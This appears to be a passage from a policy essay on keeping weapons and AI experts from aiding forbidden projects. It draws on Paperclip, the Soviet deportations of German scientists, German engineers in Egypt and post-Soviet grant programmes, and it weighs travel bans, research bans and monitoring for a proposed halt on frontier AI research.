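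The worst cases came to light slowly. Walter Schreiber, who had a major role in medical experiments on inmates, fled to Argentina in 1952 after a newspaper column described what he had done. Arthur Rudolph, a leading engineer on the V-2 ballistic missile, had asked for prisoners to work in the factory that built it, where thousands died. He left the United States only in 1984, after the Justice Department discovered his role in persecuting the prisoners. Officials had a strong reason not to look closely at a man's past when they feared that a rival would hire him if they turned him away.

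### The Soviet deportation and the British and French schemes

The Soviet Union took far more people and gave most of them no choice. According to Mick's *Serving Two Dictators*, it brought in around 3,000 German experts between 1945 and 1947. Most had already joined research laboratories that the Soviet authorities ran in their zone of Germany. On the night of 21 October 1946, Soviet troops put about 2,300 of these experts and their families on trains to the Soviet Union. Only a minority had been willing to go, and only for a limited period.

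The authorities paid the Germans well but kept them away from Soviet society and the latest Soviet research. The rocket specialists lived on Gorodomlia, an island in a lake. At first many worked hard, believing they could go home once they finished their projects. When the authorities set new targets instead, many concluded that good ideas would only prolong their stay. From 1947 some rocket specialists deliberately produced less, and after 1949 many leading scientists refused new tasks. Helmut Gröttrup, who led the rocket group, refused to help develop an anti-aircraft system, and most of his group joined him. The few who agreed returned to Germany several years later than the rest.

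The ministries could not easily punish this behaviour, because nobody can prove that a scientist is holding back an idea. Meanwhile the isolated Germans fell behind in their fields and were expensive to house and guard. The authorities began sending rocket specialists home in 1951. They kept the leading scientists for one to five years after their projects ended, because these people knew too much about recent Soviet work.

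Britain and France moved fewer people. Britain held the leading German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, a country house, to keep the Soviets from getting them. It also recruited some Germans for longer-term defence and civilian work. France hired several experts in jet propulsion and closely controlled the German institutes in its occupation zone, so it could use many scientists without moving them. Mick says the Western Allies preferred to transfer technology through documents and brought only a few hundred specialists to their own countries.

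### What the receiving countries gained

In an article about his book *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), the historian Douglas O'Reagan reports that American teams screened about three billion pages from German factories and institutes. But the Allies repeatedly found that they could not use a technology from reports alone and had to work closely with Germans over a long period. This contact also helped the Germans, who gained business partners. Within a decade, West Germany was again a leading economic and scientific power.

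The rocket programmes are the best-known test of what the experts contributed. Wernher von Braun's team helped the United States test its first ballistic missile in 1953 and later worked on its space rockets. Neufeld thinks historians of Paperclip have written too little about this work, or about the work of the specialists in the US Air Force, which took more of them than any other service.

The Soviet gain is harder to measure, partly because official Soviet histories left the Germans out. *The Forgotten Rocketeers* (Kokonos and Johnson, 2019) describes how Soviet engineers learned by copying the V-2 with German help. They launched a V-2 built from German parts in October 1947 and built their own version the next year, but it was not reliable until 1950. Boris Chertok, a senior Soviet rocket engineer, later acknowledged that the Germans had saved years of design work. Gröttrup's group also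 designed a longer-range missile that Soviet reviewers preferred to a rival Soviet design. Nobody built it, and historians disagree about how much of its design was used in the R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental missile.

The United States hired von Braun and most of his leading colleagues, but this did not keep the Soviet Union from catching up. The Soviet Union had captured less prominent German engineers and had excellent engineers of its own. It successfully launched the R-7 in August 1957 and used it to put the first satellite into orbit that October. The American hiring may still have delayed the Soviet programme, but nobody can say by how much.

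Kokonos and Johnson also trace the short-range Scud missile to a German anti-aircraft rocket that the Soviet Union had its captured engineers copy. Viktor Makeev's team developed the Scud, and in the 1980s Iran and North Korea bought some from Egypt and copied them. By the time Makeev's successors at the Makeyev Design Bureau tried to fly to North Korea in 1992, the country was already working on missiles derived from the bureau's Scud.

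### German rocket engineers in Egypt

Rocket engineers who had returned to civilian life in West Germany could still sell their skills. From 1960 a German team led by Wolfgang Pilz built missiles for Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Other Germans worked on Egyptian military aircraft, as did some Austrians described in *Agents, Scientists, and “Death Rays”* (2016).

Money was one reason to go, but engineers who wanted to build large rockets also had few other places to work. Rockets were very expensive and had no commercial use, so only a state would pay for them, and Allied controls on research had kept West Germany out of the field for years. Some of the men had already worked for more than one government. Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian aircraft engine designer, had served Nazi Germany and then worked hard for the Soviet Union in the hope of an early release. After he returned, protests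 by former colleagues kept him out of a senior post at a German company, and he then designed a jet engine for Egypt.

Egypt's missile program depended on West German technicians. In an estimate published by the National Security Archive, American intelligence judged that Egypt might deploy a few missiles by the middle of 1964 if the technicians stayed and foreign parts kept arriving. The missiles would be inaccurate and carry only about 500 pounds, and Egypt had no prospect of a nuclear warhead in the foreseeable future.

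Egypt surprised Israel when it paraded its missiles in 1962, and Isser Harel, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, started a campaign against the German engineers working on them. *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oren, 2022) draws on a secret history of the campaign that the Mossad wrote in 1982. Agents broke into offices, read the engineers' mail and posted bombs to them, which sometimes injured secretaries or laboratory assistants instead. They also recruited informers, including the former SS officer Otto Skorzeny, and proposed jobs in Germany to some of the engineers. Early in 1963 the Swiss police arrested two men, one of them an Israeli, for threatening the daughter of the rocket expert Hans Goercke to make him come home, and a Swiss court convicted them.

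In September 1964 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard said that he had no legal means of stopping West German scientists from working in Egypt, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Disagrees with Erhard on Scientists Working for Nasser* (1964). His government and German industry offered them money and jobs instead. The aircraft manufacturer Junkers announced that it had already hired missile experts who did not want to extend their contracts in Egypt, according to the agency's *German Aircraft Makers Say Scientists in Egypt Seek Return Home*.

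About 500 Germans were still at the Egyptian factories in the autumn of 1964, roughly two years after the campaign of bombs and threats began. The attacks may have kept some of them in Egypt. Pilz said he would not return to West Germany because the authorities there could not guarantee his safety, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*.

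Better pay at home did not at first reduce the number of Germans in Egypt either. About 125 of the 500 planned to leave for better-paid German jobs at the end of 1964. But the agency's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* says that more than 120 replacements arrived within weeks and the total rose. The replacements may have been less experienced, but Egypt could still recruit people.

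Germans left Egypt in larger numbers in 1965, the year Nasser received the East German head of state and West Germany established diplomatic relations with Israel. *Crisis and Catharsis in the Middle East, 1965* (Speier, 1967) analyses this crisis. At least 80 Germans left within five months. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo* attributed the departures to low morale because of the quarrel between Egypt and West Germany, Egypt's shortage of foreign currency to pay them, and the German offers. Pilz refused to renew his contract and left secretly. His lawyer confirmed that no German then held a senior post in the missile programme.

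The timing suggests that money had more effect than violence. Egypt replaced the people it lost when only the German side improved its offers, but once Egypt could no longer pay, the scientists left and did not come back. However, the agency relied heavily on unnamed sources in Cairo, who contradicted each other. In *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt*, Germans still working there denied that higher salaries had lured their colleagues away. They had a reason to deny it, because admitting it would look mercenary, but German officials also had a reason to claim that their offers had worked.

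The dates also do not rule out a delayed effect of the attacks. Some engineers may have decided in 1963 to leave when their contracts ended, and others may never have applied. Even the Mossad's historians, who had every reason to credit their own service, were not certain that the campaign had been worthwhile. Oren concludes that its part in the failure of Nasser's missiles is "far from clear".

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reportedly offered to replace Egypt's German engineers with Russian experts, but Nasser preferred to keep the Germans. Losing the Germans ended Egypt's attempt to build its own missiles, but Egypt later had Soviet Scuds, including the ones it passed to Iran and North Korea.

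### Hiring former Soviet scientists after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States could have tried something like Paperclip again. Richard Eisner argued in The Scientist, a magazine for researchers, that the country should employ former Soviet weapons scientists who had already arrived as refugees and immigrants. He wrote that they would accept entry-level jobs and that hiring them would prevent proliferation at modest cost. In October 1992 Congress passed the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act, which let up to 750 specialists in weapons-related and other advanced fields immigrate without a job offer. Universities and companies in America, Europe and Israel hired many other former Soviet scientists through ordinary hiring, but few of them for their weapons experience.

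Even if the United States had used all 750 places for senior weapons scientists, it would have taken only 1 to 2.5 percent of the 30,000 to 75,000 who science centre officials thought were working in 1991. Relocating more of them would have been expensive. Former Soviet physicists in the United States could earn $50,000 a year, while a senior scientist could claim at most $4,840 from the ISTC. One American salary could therefore support ten scientists in Russia, even before counting the cost of moving a family.

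Western governments also needed Russia's consent for most of what they wanted to do there, such as visiting closed laboratories and securing warheads. A campaign to remove Russia's best weapons designers would have looked like Paperclip, with Russia as the defeated country. It would also have left institutes that held dangerous pathogens or nuclear material with fewer people who knew how to look after them. Russia already had a very large arsenal, so a designer who stayed there gave it little that it lacked, whereas von Braun had given the United States a good deal that it lacked.

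But a scientist who stayed at home on a part-time grant could still talk to foreign visitors, and was much more likely to accept an offer from Baghdad than one who had settled in Illinois with his family. For a few people with exceptional skills and little protection at home, relocation was probably the safer choice. The two policies could also work together, provided that visas did not go to the leaders of the teams that the grants were meant to hold together.

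### What relocation would do to an AI agreement

*The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman 2025) argues that the United States should revive some of Paperclip's ruthlessness and draw AI researchers away from China and Russia, partly to weaken those countries. This makes sense if the two sides are racing, but if they have agreed to stop, it would threaten the agreement.

Suppose the United States and China each have 1,000 idle frontier AI staff, and 200 of them move from China to the United States. The United States now has 1,200 and China 800, a 50 percent lead. The newcomers might work only on medical software and break no rule, but if the agreement collapsed, the United States could restart with a much stronger team. Chinese officials would know this, and might stop their experts from travelling or start a secret project before more of them left. The parties to an agreement would therefore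 probably need to promise not to recruit each other's frontier staff.

States could make an exception for whistleblowers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have states offer asylum to people who report secret AI projects, and to their families. But a researcher who exposes a hidden laboratory and then settles in a rival country brings his knowledge with him, so the accused government could describe the asylum as recruitment. Settling whistleblowers in a third country and barring them from restricted research would weaken that complaint.

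Relocation is better suited to scientists in states outside the agreement, because all the members would gain from shrinking a team that none of them controls. If an outside state has 40 people able to build a frontier model, resettling 30 of them might stop the project. But relocation would work less well than it did with rocket engineers, because someone who has moved can still advise former colleagues online. Rehman warns that a hostile government may threaten the relatives of scientists who leave, so he would let the most valuable scientists bring their extended families.

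An offer of resettlement that takes years to arrange may also arrive after the home government has made a better one. More than 100,000 information technology specialists left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Most settled in neighbouring countries, largely because America and Europe would not give them visas. Russia has since attracted many of its emigrants back with cheap mortgages and exemption from military service.

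A halt to AI research could also drive researchers out of America. In 1955 the United States expelled Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket expert whom it had falsely accused of spying, and he went on to found China's missile programme. About 69 percent of Silicon Valley's technology workers were born abroad, and 16 percent of the total come from China. Many foreign researchers in America hold visas that depend on their jobs. If an agreement closed their laboratories and the visa rules stayed the same, some of the country's most skilled AI researchers might have to go home.

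### Did Paperclip show that pay can control researchers?

Scher and colleagues cite Paperclip as evidence that a government can keep researchers working for its own ends just by paying them well. Some of the record supports them. Of the first 16 German recruits who became permanent residents at Fort Monmouth, 11 still worked there twenty years later. In 1945 an American who interrogated the rocket team's leaders called them "mercenaries who want to sell their weapon", according to the Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex*.

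But more than pay kept the recruits in place. In their first years many had no visa, lived in military custody and knew that officials were reading their letters. Later they had American citizenship and careers to protect. Some still left for better offers. Kurt Lehovec, a semiconductor physicist at Fort Monmouth, left government work in 1952 because industry paid much more. His move did the United States no harm, since he joined an American company, but a state that relied on salaries to keep AI researchers out of secret projects could lose them if those projects paid more.

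The recruits were also doing work they knew and, in many cases, loved. The army paid von Braun to build rockets, which he already wanted to do. A restraint agreement would pay AI researchers to give up their favourite work, perhaps for decades. Paperclip gives no evidence on how much that would cost, because it did not require its recruits to stop their work.

The German specialists in the Soviet Union come closer to such a test. Many of them stopped producing new ideas, and their knowledge went out of date while the state kept paying them. A government that wanted research to stop would count both as success. But the specialists stopped because they wanted to go home, and they lost touch with their fields because guards isolated them. A government that used only money would have to persuade researchers to stop even though they were free to leave, follow the latest papers and work on their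 own ideas in the evening.

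## Limiting where experts may work and travel

Grants and visas leave the final decision to scientists, who can turn them down, or accept them and still talk to anyone they like. A government that does not want to depend on their choice can pass laws that forbid them to leave the country, do certain research, disclose certain facts or join certain employers, and can punish those who disobey. Passing such laws costs little money, but the government then has to find the people who break them, and those who obey may come to resent it.

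### Keeping people who know secrets at home

Soviet citizens needed what amounted to an exit visa from Communist Party officials to travel abroad. According to Ryzhkov (2014), a Russian opposition politician, officials told millions of people they could never leave, on the pretext that they might reveal state secrets. Weapons scientists almost never got out. But the state also paid them well and kept their closed cities supplied, so it is hard to say how much the travel ban achieved by itself.

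The Russian constitution of 1993 guarantees the right to leave the country. A 1996 statute, outlined in UNHCR's *Federal Law No. 114-FZ of 1996*, repeats the guarantee but allows temporary limits on grounds that include access to top-secret information. The limit normally lasts up to five years after the person last had access, and a government commission can extend it to ten. Weapons knowledge can stay useful after the limit ends. An engineer who gave up secret work at the end of 1991 could normally have travelled freely by the end of 1996, when a country without nuclear weapons would still have valued his knowledge of warheads.

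Russia has tightened enforcement in recent years. Since December 2023 a Russian under a travel ban has had five days to hand in his passport, according to Asia-Plus' *Russians banned from travelling abroad have to hand over foreign passports* (2023). In May 2024 President Vladimir Putin ordered everyone with access to state secrets to give the security services at least 30 days' notice of any foreign trip, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russians with access to state secrets ordered to notify FSB* (2024). The notice gives officials time to look into the traveller's hosts, but they still won't hear what he says to them. Neither rule affects an expert who advises a foreign client by e-mail from home.

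### Banning research in occupied Germany

The four powers that occupied Germany restricted research as well as researchers. On 29 April 1946 their Allied Control Council issued Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), which banned all applied research of a mainly military nature. It also banned all applied research in certain fields, whatever its purpose, including nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rocket and jet propulsion, and ship construction. Researchers in certain other fields needed written permission from the commander of their occupation zone.

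The law was more lenient toward fundamental research, meaning the search for new knowledge without a practical aim. Scientists could do it unless it was mainly military or needed an installation whose size or special construction would also make it valuable for weapons work. So a German physicist could calculate how air flows over a wing but could not run a large wind tunnel. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues also limits equipment, but an AI researcher can learn a lot with the sixteen unmonitored chips it allows, probably more than an aerodynamicist could by hand calculation.

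Only institutes authorised by the zone commander could do research. They had to register their technical staff and report every four months on each problem studied, its possible uses and the source of its funds, with enough data for an expert to check the results. The commander could inspect the institutes and demand their accounts. The heads of institutes and departments were personally responsible for compliance. The Allied Control Council set penalties of up to five years in prison, or hard labour, and in serious cases death or hard labour for life. The occupiers did not punish people for past weapons work, and Article VI ruled it out as a ground for dismissal.

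German institutes did file their reports, and CIA's *Research Establishments* lists a complete set from the American zone for 1946 to 1948. The ban also pushed some experts into harmless work. DLR's *Resourceful post-World War II research under Allied control* describes how Hermann Blenk, who had run an aeronautical research institute in Braunschweig, went on to study cleaning seeds with wind and blowing grain through pipes. Former colleagues at Göttingen developed a way to sort peas by floating them, and specialists in aircraft icing helped the town's slaughterhouse improve its refrigeration. Albert Betz, a leading aerodynamicist, patented a clothes hanger.

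*Pushed into Pragmatism* (Hall, 2017) describes a serious gap in the law, based on British records. The law controlled research establishments, so it did not cover scientists who were out of work, many of them because of the ban itself. In July 1946 a British board warned that these scientists would "find a ready market for their services with the Russians". British naval officials thought hunger troubled them less than "the virtual certainty of mental starvation" if they stayed in western Germany.

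The board considered imprisoning the most important experts permanently but decided this was unworkable. Under Operation Matchbox, the British held many specialists and their families in a "transit hotel", gave them extra rations and a small allowance, and had the specialists write reports on their research. They lived better than most Germans but had little prospect of a real job. Hall says detention left many of them intensely dissatisfied and made some more willing to work for the Soviet Union.

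Conditions in the Soviet zone made the problem worse. In *Science as Reparations* (Edelstein, 1948), a former American adviser on reparations reported that scientists there received money, supplies and privileges. In the American zone, research projects needed approval from officials who understood little science, and separate offices supervised universities and industry. The physicist Werner Heisenberg said the Soviet Union was offering German atomic experts 6,000 roubles a month, then about $500.

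British officials came to believe that the best way to keep scientists was to let them do peaceful research. They reopened institutes and restored journals and foreign contacts, and Marshall Plan aid later paid for books and equipment. When the British surveyed scientists at Göttingen in 1948, most of the discontent had gone. But Hall attributes the change largely to growing fear of the Soviet Union, so it is unclear from the survey how much the better conditions contributed.

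After West Germany was founded, the Western powers kept control of military research under the occupation statute (Federal Register, 1949). They lifted the bans on applied nuclear physics, aerodynamics and rocket propulsion only when the country regained its sovereignty in 1955 (Ritter, *Big Science in Germany Past and Present*). Meanwhile, many aeronautics experts went abroad, though many later returned (Von Gersdorff, *Transfer of German Aeronautical Knowledge After 1945*, 2004). Law No. 25 probably kept Germany from developing rockets, but occupying armies enforced it. It did not destroy the skills, since German engineers were building missiles in Egypt five years after the bans ended.

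### Making knowledge secret from the start

In the United States, Congress chose to control information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data for information on designing, making and using atomic weapons and on producing the material for them. This information is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen working at home, and it stays secret until the government releases it. Lawyers call this "born secret". People had to undergo background checks before they got access. Anyone who passed the data to a foreign power could face long imprisonment or, under the original act, death. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that private companies could build a civilian nuclear industry.

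The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left weapons scientists free to resign, change jobs or move, as long as they did not disclose secrets. Prosecutions were rare, so it is hard to know how many disclosures the act prevented. It came too late to protect the first bomb design, which Klaus Fuchs had already given to the Soviet Union. It also cut off Britain's access to American nuclear information, and Britain then built its own bomb.

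It is also unclear how far the American government may go in applying the "born secret" rule to private citizens. In 1979 it got a court order to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the rule violates the constitutional protection of free speech, as a note to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* points out. *Article VIII* is part of a draft treaty on the website of a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 1996 a federal court in California held that source code is a form of speech, which would make it harder to ban the publication of AI methods in the United States.

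Scher cites the act as a precedent for controlling AI research ideas, but he concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small and hard to guard. Officials can recognise a nuclear secret fairly easily, because few people need to know the dimensions of a warhead except for weapons work. They cannot infer the purpose of most improvements in AI training in the same way.

### Export rules that apply to people

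American export law already controls some of what chip and AI experts may share. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that national's home country. An American chip company must therefore get a licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa can read a controlled manufacturing recipe. The rule does not cover sharing with permanent residents or refugees, and it exempts published information and basic research that the researchers intend to publish.

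These exemptions leave much of the knowledge that matters in AI uncontrolled, since researchers publish many of their methods and most training code is not on the control list. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list, but four months later announced that it would withdraw the regulation. The controls cover chip manufacturing much better, because the list includes many of its technologies.

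In October 2022 the department began requiring American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China, even if no American product was involved. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Executives of Chinese chip companies who were American citizens had to give up either their citizenship or their jobs. A year later the department exempted most people working for companies based in the United States or allied countries.

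The 2022 rule is the closest existing model for a ban on working for a foreign AI project, because it applies to Americans wherever they live. It worked quickly, mainly because large companies withdrew their people at once rather than risk a penalty. If a project were secret, the government would have no such company to threaten. Americans could also escape the rule by giving up their citizenship, as at least one prominent Chinese chip executive reportedly did.

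### China's travel limits on AI researchers

China has directly restricted the movement of its AI experts. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention, the company's staff began handing in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Around the same time, the authorities warned leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. Officials feared that travellers might leak technical information, that American companies might buy valuable technology, or that the United States might detain executives to gain leverage in negotiations.

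In May 2026 Bloomberg reported a broader Chinese rule that requires people doing "advanced AI work" at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before they travel abroad, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that new rules on foreign investment have also restricted companies from sending technical staff across borders since 1 July 2026.

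The evidence for the travel rule is fairly thin. The other accounts, including The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, repeat Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources. The Next Web adds that rules and official guidance are hard to tell apart in practice. It is also too early to know the effect. The limits may keep some researchers from taking jobs in America, but they may also persuade Chinese students already there not to go home, because they could lose the freedom to leave again.

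China now uses such limits to try to keep its experts from a competitor. If it kept them after signing a restraint agreement, American officials would find it harder to interview Chinese researchers and might suspect that China was holding a team together for a secret project.

### Non-compete clauses and paid leave

Companies use contracts to limit where their staff can work next. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. An employer can also impose a long notice period and pay the employee to stay at home, which the British call garden leave. According to press reports in April 2025, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had held some of its British staff to non-compete clauses lasting up to a year while still paying them. British courts enforce such a clause if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs.

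In California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, non-compete clauses are void, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the state has refused to recognise them even when the employee signed the contract elsewhere. North Dakota, Oklahoma and Minnesota also ban nearly all non-competes. Florida has allowed them to last up to four years for well-paid staff since 2025. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers and technical staff, provided the employer pays compensation every month.

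Paid leave protects a company mainly because training methods improve so fast that what a researcher knows loses much of its value while he waits. During a halt, his knowledge would mostly keep its value. If nobody lawfully improved on the methods of 2026, an expert could join a secret project five years later with knowledge still close to the best available. The leave would have to last as long as the halt, and a laboratory that had closed its frontier research would have little reason to pay for it.

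Non-competes are also hard to enforce against secret projects. A company has to notice that a former employee has joined a competitor, and staff at a secret project would not announce their new jobs. A national law banning restricted research would avoid the problem in California, because federal statutes override state contract rules, but the government would still have to find the people who broke it.

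### Keeping track of researchers

Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a ban on AI research, several of which focus on people. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most effective ways to find a secret project. He suggests secure and anonymous reporting channels, offers of asylum, and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that runs a secret laboratory will probably not pay a fine, so the members of an agreement would need to fund the rewards themselves.

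Whistleblowing works best against large projects. Suppose each member of a secret project independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 100 staff, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 87 percent. With ten staff, which might be enough if AI systems did most of the work, the chance falls to about 18 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because the organisers would choose people they trusted and the staff would influence one another.

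Inspectors could also interview researchers about what they had worked on since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But if that country were running a secret project, the researcher might be afraid to mention it in front of the country's official. Scher also lists polygraph tests, which the CIA and the National Security Agency require of all their personnel, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable.

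Scher proposes placing full-time auditors from the verification body in laboratories that openly do work close to the forbidden kind. The American nuclear regulator has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Other measures include monitoring software on researchers' work computers and, if necessary, secured offices where personal devices are banned. An auditor in an AI laboratory would have a harder job than one at a power plant, because a researcher can work out a new training method on paper at home. Scher thinks automated code review would be more useful than auditors at these laboratories.

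Like Law No. 25, all of these workplace measures stop covering researchers once they resign. Article IX of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website tries to close this gap by letting an international body monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who had done restricted research or now worked in neighbouring fields. This would help inspectors notice if several experts on the same problem left their jobs in the same month. Scher does not include such tracking among his 28 measures, and it would probably be the most intrusive part of the system, because it would apply to people no one suspected of anything.

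### How much a criminal ban would deter

Scher informally estimates that a criminal ban would cut frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He reasons that most people and companies obey the law, partly because they fear the consequences and partly because breaking it carries a stigma, and he expects that investors would withdraw. He has no data from a comparable ban. Under the draft agreement, each country "prohibits and prevents" the research, but the draft does not specify the punishments.

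The most important unknown is how likely offenders are to get caught. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does. Scher says that his figure depends on credible enforcement, and small clusters of chips are hard to find. A law with a twenty-year sentence that almost never led to an arrest might deter less than one with a two-year sentence that usually did.

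Criminal law also does little to deter people whose own government has ordered the work, because they have no reason to fear the police unless the regime changes or they travel abroad. Scher proposes that national leaders publicly declare that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. A note to the book's draft treaty suggests exploring whether international law on crimes against humanity could cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

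Even if the estimate is right, the danger might fall less than the effort does. The people most likely to stop are those with families, mortgages and easy alternatives. Those who carry on would include the most determined and those protected by a state. The estimate also concerns people who respond to threats, and a stolen AI system able to do research would not respond to them.

### Objections and replies

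A travel ban restricts the right to leave one's country, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees. The United States and Russia have ratified this treaty, and China has signed but not ratified it. The treaty permits limits that are set by law and necessary for national security. Governments could more easily defend a short ban on a few hundred named people than an indefinite one on everyone who has trained a large model. A stronger objection to travel bans on AI staff is that they would not stop remote work or secret projects at home. The Australian Institute of International Affairs advises democracies not to copy China's controls, and to keep their AI experts through better funding and a sense of civic purpose. That advice is about competition for talent, however, and does not address what a government should do about a researcher who wants to continue forbidden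 work.

Restrictions on research itself threaten free inquiry. The book's draft treaty would forbid countries to assist banned research, including by teaching or publishing it. Its restricted categories include research into any AI paradigm beyond machine learning, which could affect a theorist who owns no chips. In 1945 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued against such broad controls on German science. He wrote that fundamental discoveries took so long to become useful that pure research posed no particular threat, so it would be enough to ban some applied work, license the rest and inspect laboratories without warning. His argument is weaker for AI, where a company can put a new idea into a model within months. The treaty would let researchers ask an international body to rule on whether their work was allowed, and the body could narrow the categories as it learned more, or widen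 them.

Governments may use these powers for purposes that have nothing to do with weapons or AI. In Russia, travel limits that once covered people with state secrets have spread to others. The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans Fired FSB Agents From Traveling Abroad* (2019) reports a five-year ban on dismissed security officers, whether or not they had known any secrets. The Moscow Times (2023) described informal limits on many other officials, which appeared to have no legal basis, while the Kremlin denied that a ban existed. The New Times' *Lawyers working on cases involving state secrets have been restricted* (2025) reports that since 2024 the authorities have also been able to stop defence lawyers from leaving the country if they have seen top-secret files. The risk of losing their passports gives lawyers a reason to refuse such cases.

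Scher names political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance as major risks of his proposals. As one safeguard, he suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, should approve searches. He also notes that some measures, such as whistleblower channels, give a government little to abuse. The judge could stop foreign inspectors from overreaching but would have no power over what a government did to its own citizens in the name of the agreement.

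Restrictions may also drive out the people they are meant to keep, as the British found with their transit hotel. Ryzhkov argues that travel bans breed a siege mentality and hostility to the West. In 1946 the British responded by keeping the bans on weapons research and making everything else easier, and planners could similarly combine restrictions with pay. AI researchers would have fewer places to go than the Germans did if most countries joined the agreement and kept chips away from the rest. But governments would need researchers' help to find secret projects, and a researcher whom the state has watched and confined for years may not want to report anything to it.

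## Judging whether a programme worked

Grants, visas and travel bans are meant to keep experts from selling their skills, but nobody can directly count the sales they prevent. An evaluator would have to know how many sales would have taken place without the programme and subtract the number that took place anyway. Even the number that took place is uncertain. Vyacheslav Danilenko had finished his work in Iran by the end of 2002, but press reports such as The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) made his case widely known only years later, so an evaluator who counted publicly known leaks in 2003 would have missed him.

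### The missing comparison

Evaluators compare what happened with what would have happened without the programme, which they call the counterfactual. Suppose a centre pays 1,000 scientists and two of them sell their skills anyway. If two would have sold them without the money, the centre prevented no sales. If four would have, it halved the number of sales, and if fifty would have, it prevented nearly all of them. The centre's files would look the same in all three cases.

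The years before the grants began give a rough idea of what would have happened without them. For about three years after the Soviet collapse, the science centres paid hardly anyone in the weapons institutes. Some missile engineers tried to leave for North Korea during that time, but nobody confirmed that a nuclear expert had gone to a state seeking the bomb. If only Western money could prevent a mass exodus, some of the exodus should have happened then. However, the early years may understate the later danger, because scientists could still hope that the crisis would pass and Western governments had been promising help since 1992. Staff at Chelyabinsk-70 also waited longer for their wages in 1996, when grants were arriving, than in 1993.

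Sales are also too rare for ordinary statistics. Suppose that one unpaid scientist in 500 sells his skills within five years, and that a grant halves the risk. Researchers who followed 300 scientists with grants and 300 without would expect 0.3 sales among those with grants and 0.6 among those without, so they might well find none. With 15,000 in each group they would expect 15 and 30, but only if they discovered every sale. Researchers have therefore studied things that are more common and easier to observe, such as what scientists say they would do and whether they stay in science.

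### What Russian scientists said they would do

In 2002 and 2003 Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been refused, and 38 percent had never applied. In a lecture summarized by the Wilson Center, Ball said that to her knowledge the survey was the first systematic comparison of participants in American nonproliferation programmes with nonparticipants. The ISTC had by then been approving projects for more than eight years.

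The Ministry of Atomic Energy would not let the researchers into its institutes, so they could not question the staff of the two main warhead design laboratories. They instead chose scientists elsewhere whose fields could be useful for weapons. The State Department paid for the study through its ISTC programme to find out what its support for Russian science had achieved.

About 21 percent of the scientists were likely to consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less likely to consider it. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing than the others. The share was 12 percent among those with Western grants and 25 percent among those without. In a conference paper from February 2005, Ball and Gerber added that Russian grants made no such difference. They concluded that Western assistance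 works.

The reported rates of 12 percent for scientists with Western grants and 25 percent for those without don't quite fit the overall rate of 21 percent. Since half the sample had grants, the overall rate should be 18.5 percent, or about 111 people, whereas 21 percent would be about 126. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even 12.4 and 25.4 average less than 19. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) gives the overall share in its abstract as one-fifth, which is close to either number. The 12 and 25 may have come from a statistical model that adjusted for age and other traits, in which case they need not average to the raw total, or the lecture summary may contain an error. The main result probably doesn't depend on this discrepancy. If 21 and 12 percent are both right, the rate among scientists without grants would be 30 percent, and the difference between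 the two groups would be larger.

A difference this big is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, a simple random sample would put the true gap between 7 and 19 percentage points. The real range is somewhat wider, because the scientists came from only twenty institutes and colleagues tend to share opinions.

### Why people with grants might differ anyway

Western funders did not choose scientists at random, which creates a problem statisticians call selection. A scientist who wins a Western grant is likely to have contacts in the West, good English and a reputation to lose, any of which might make him less interested in working for North Korea even without the grant.

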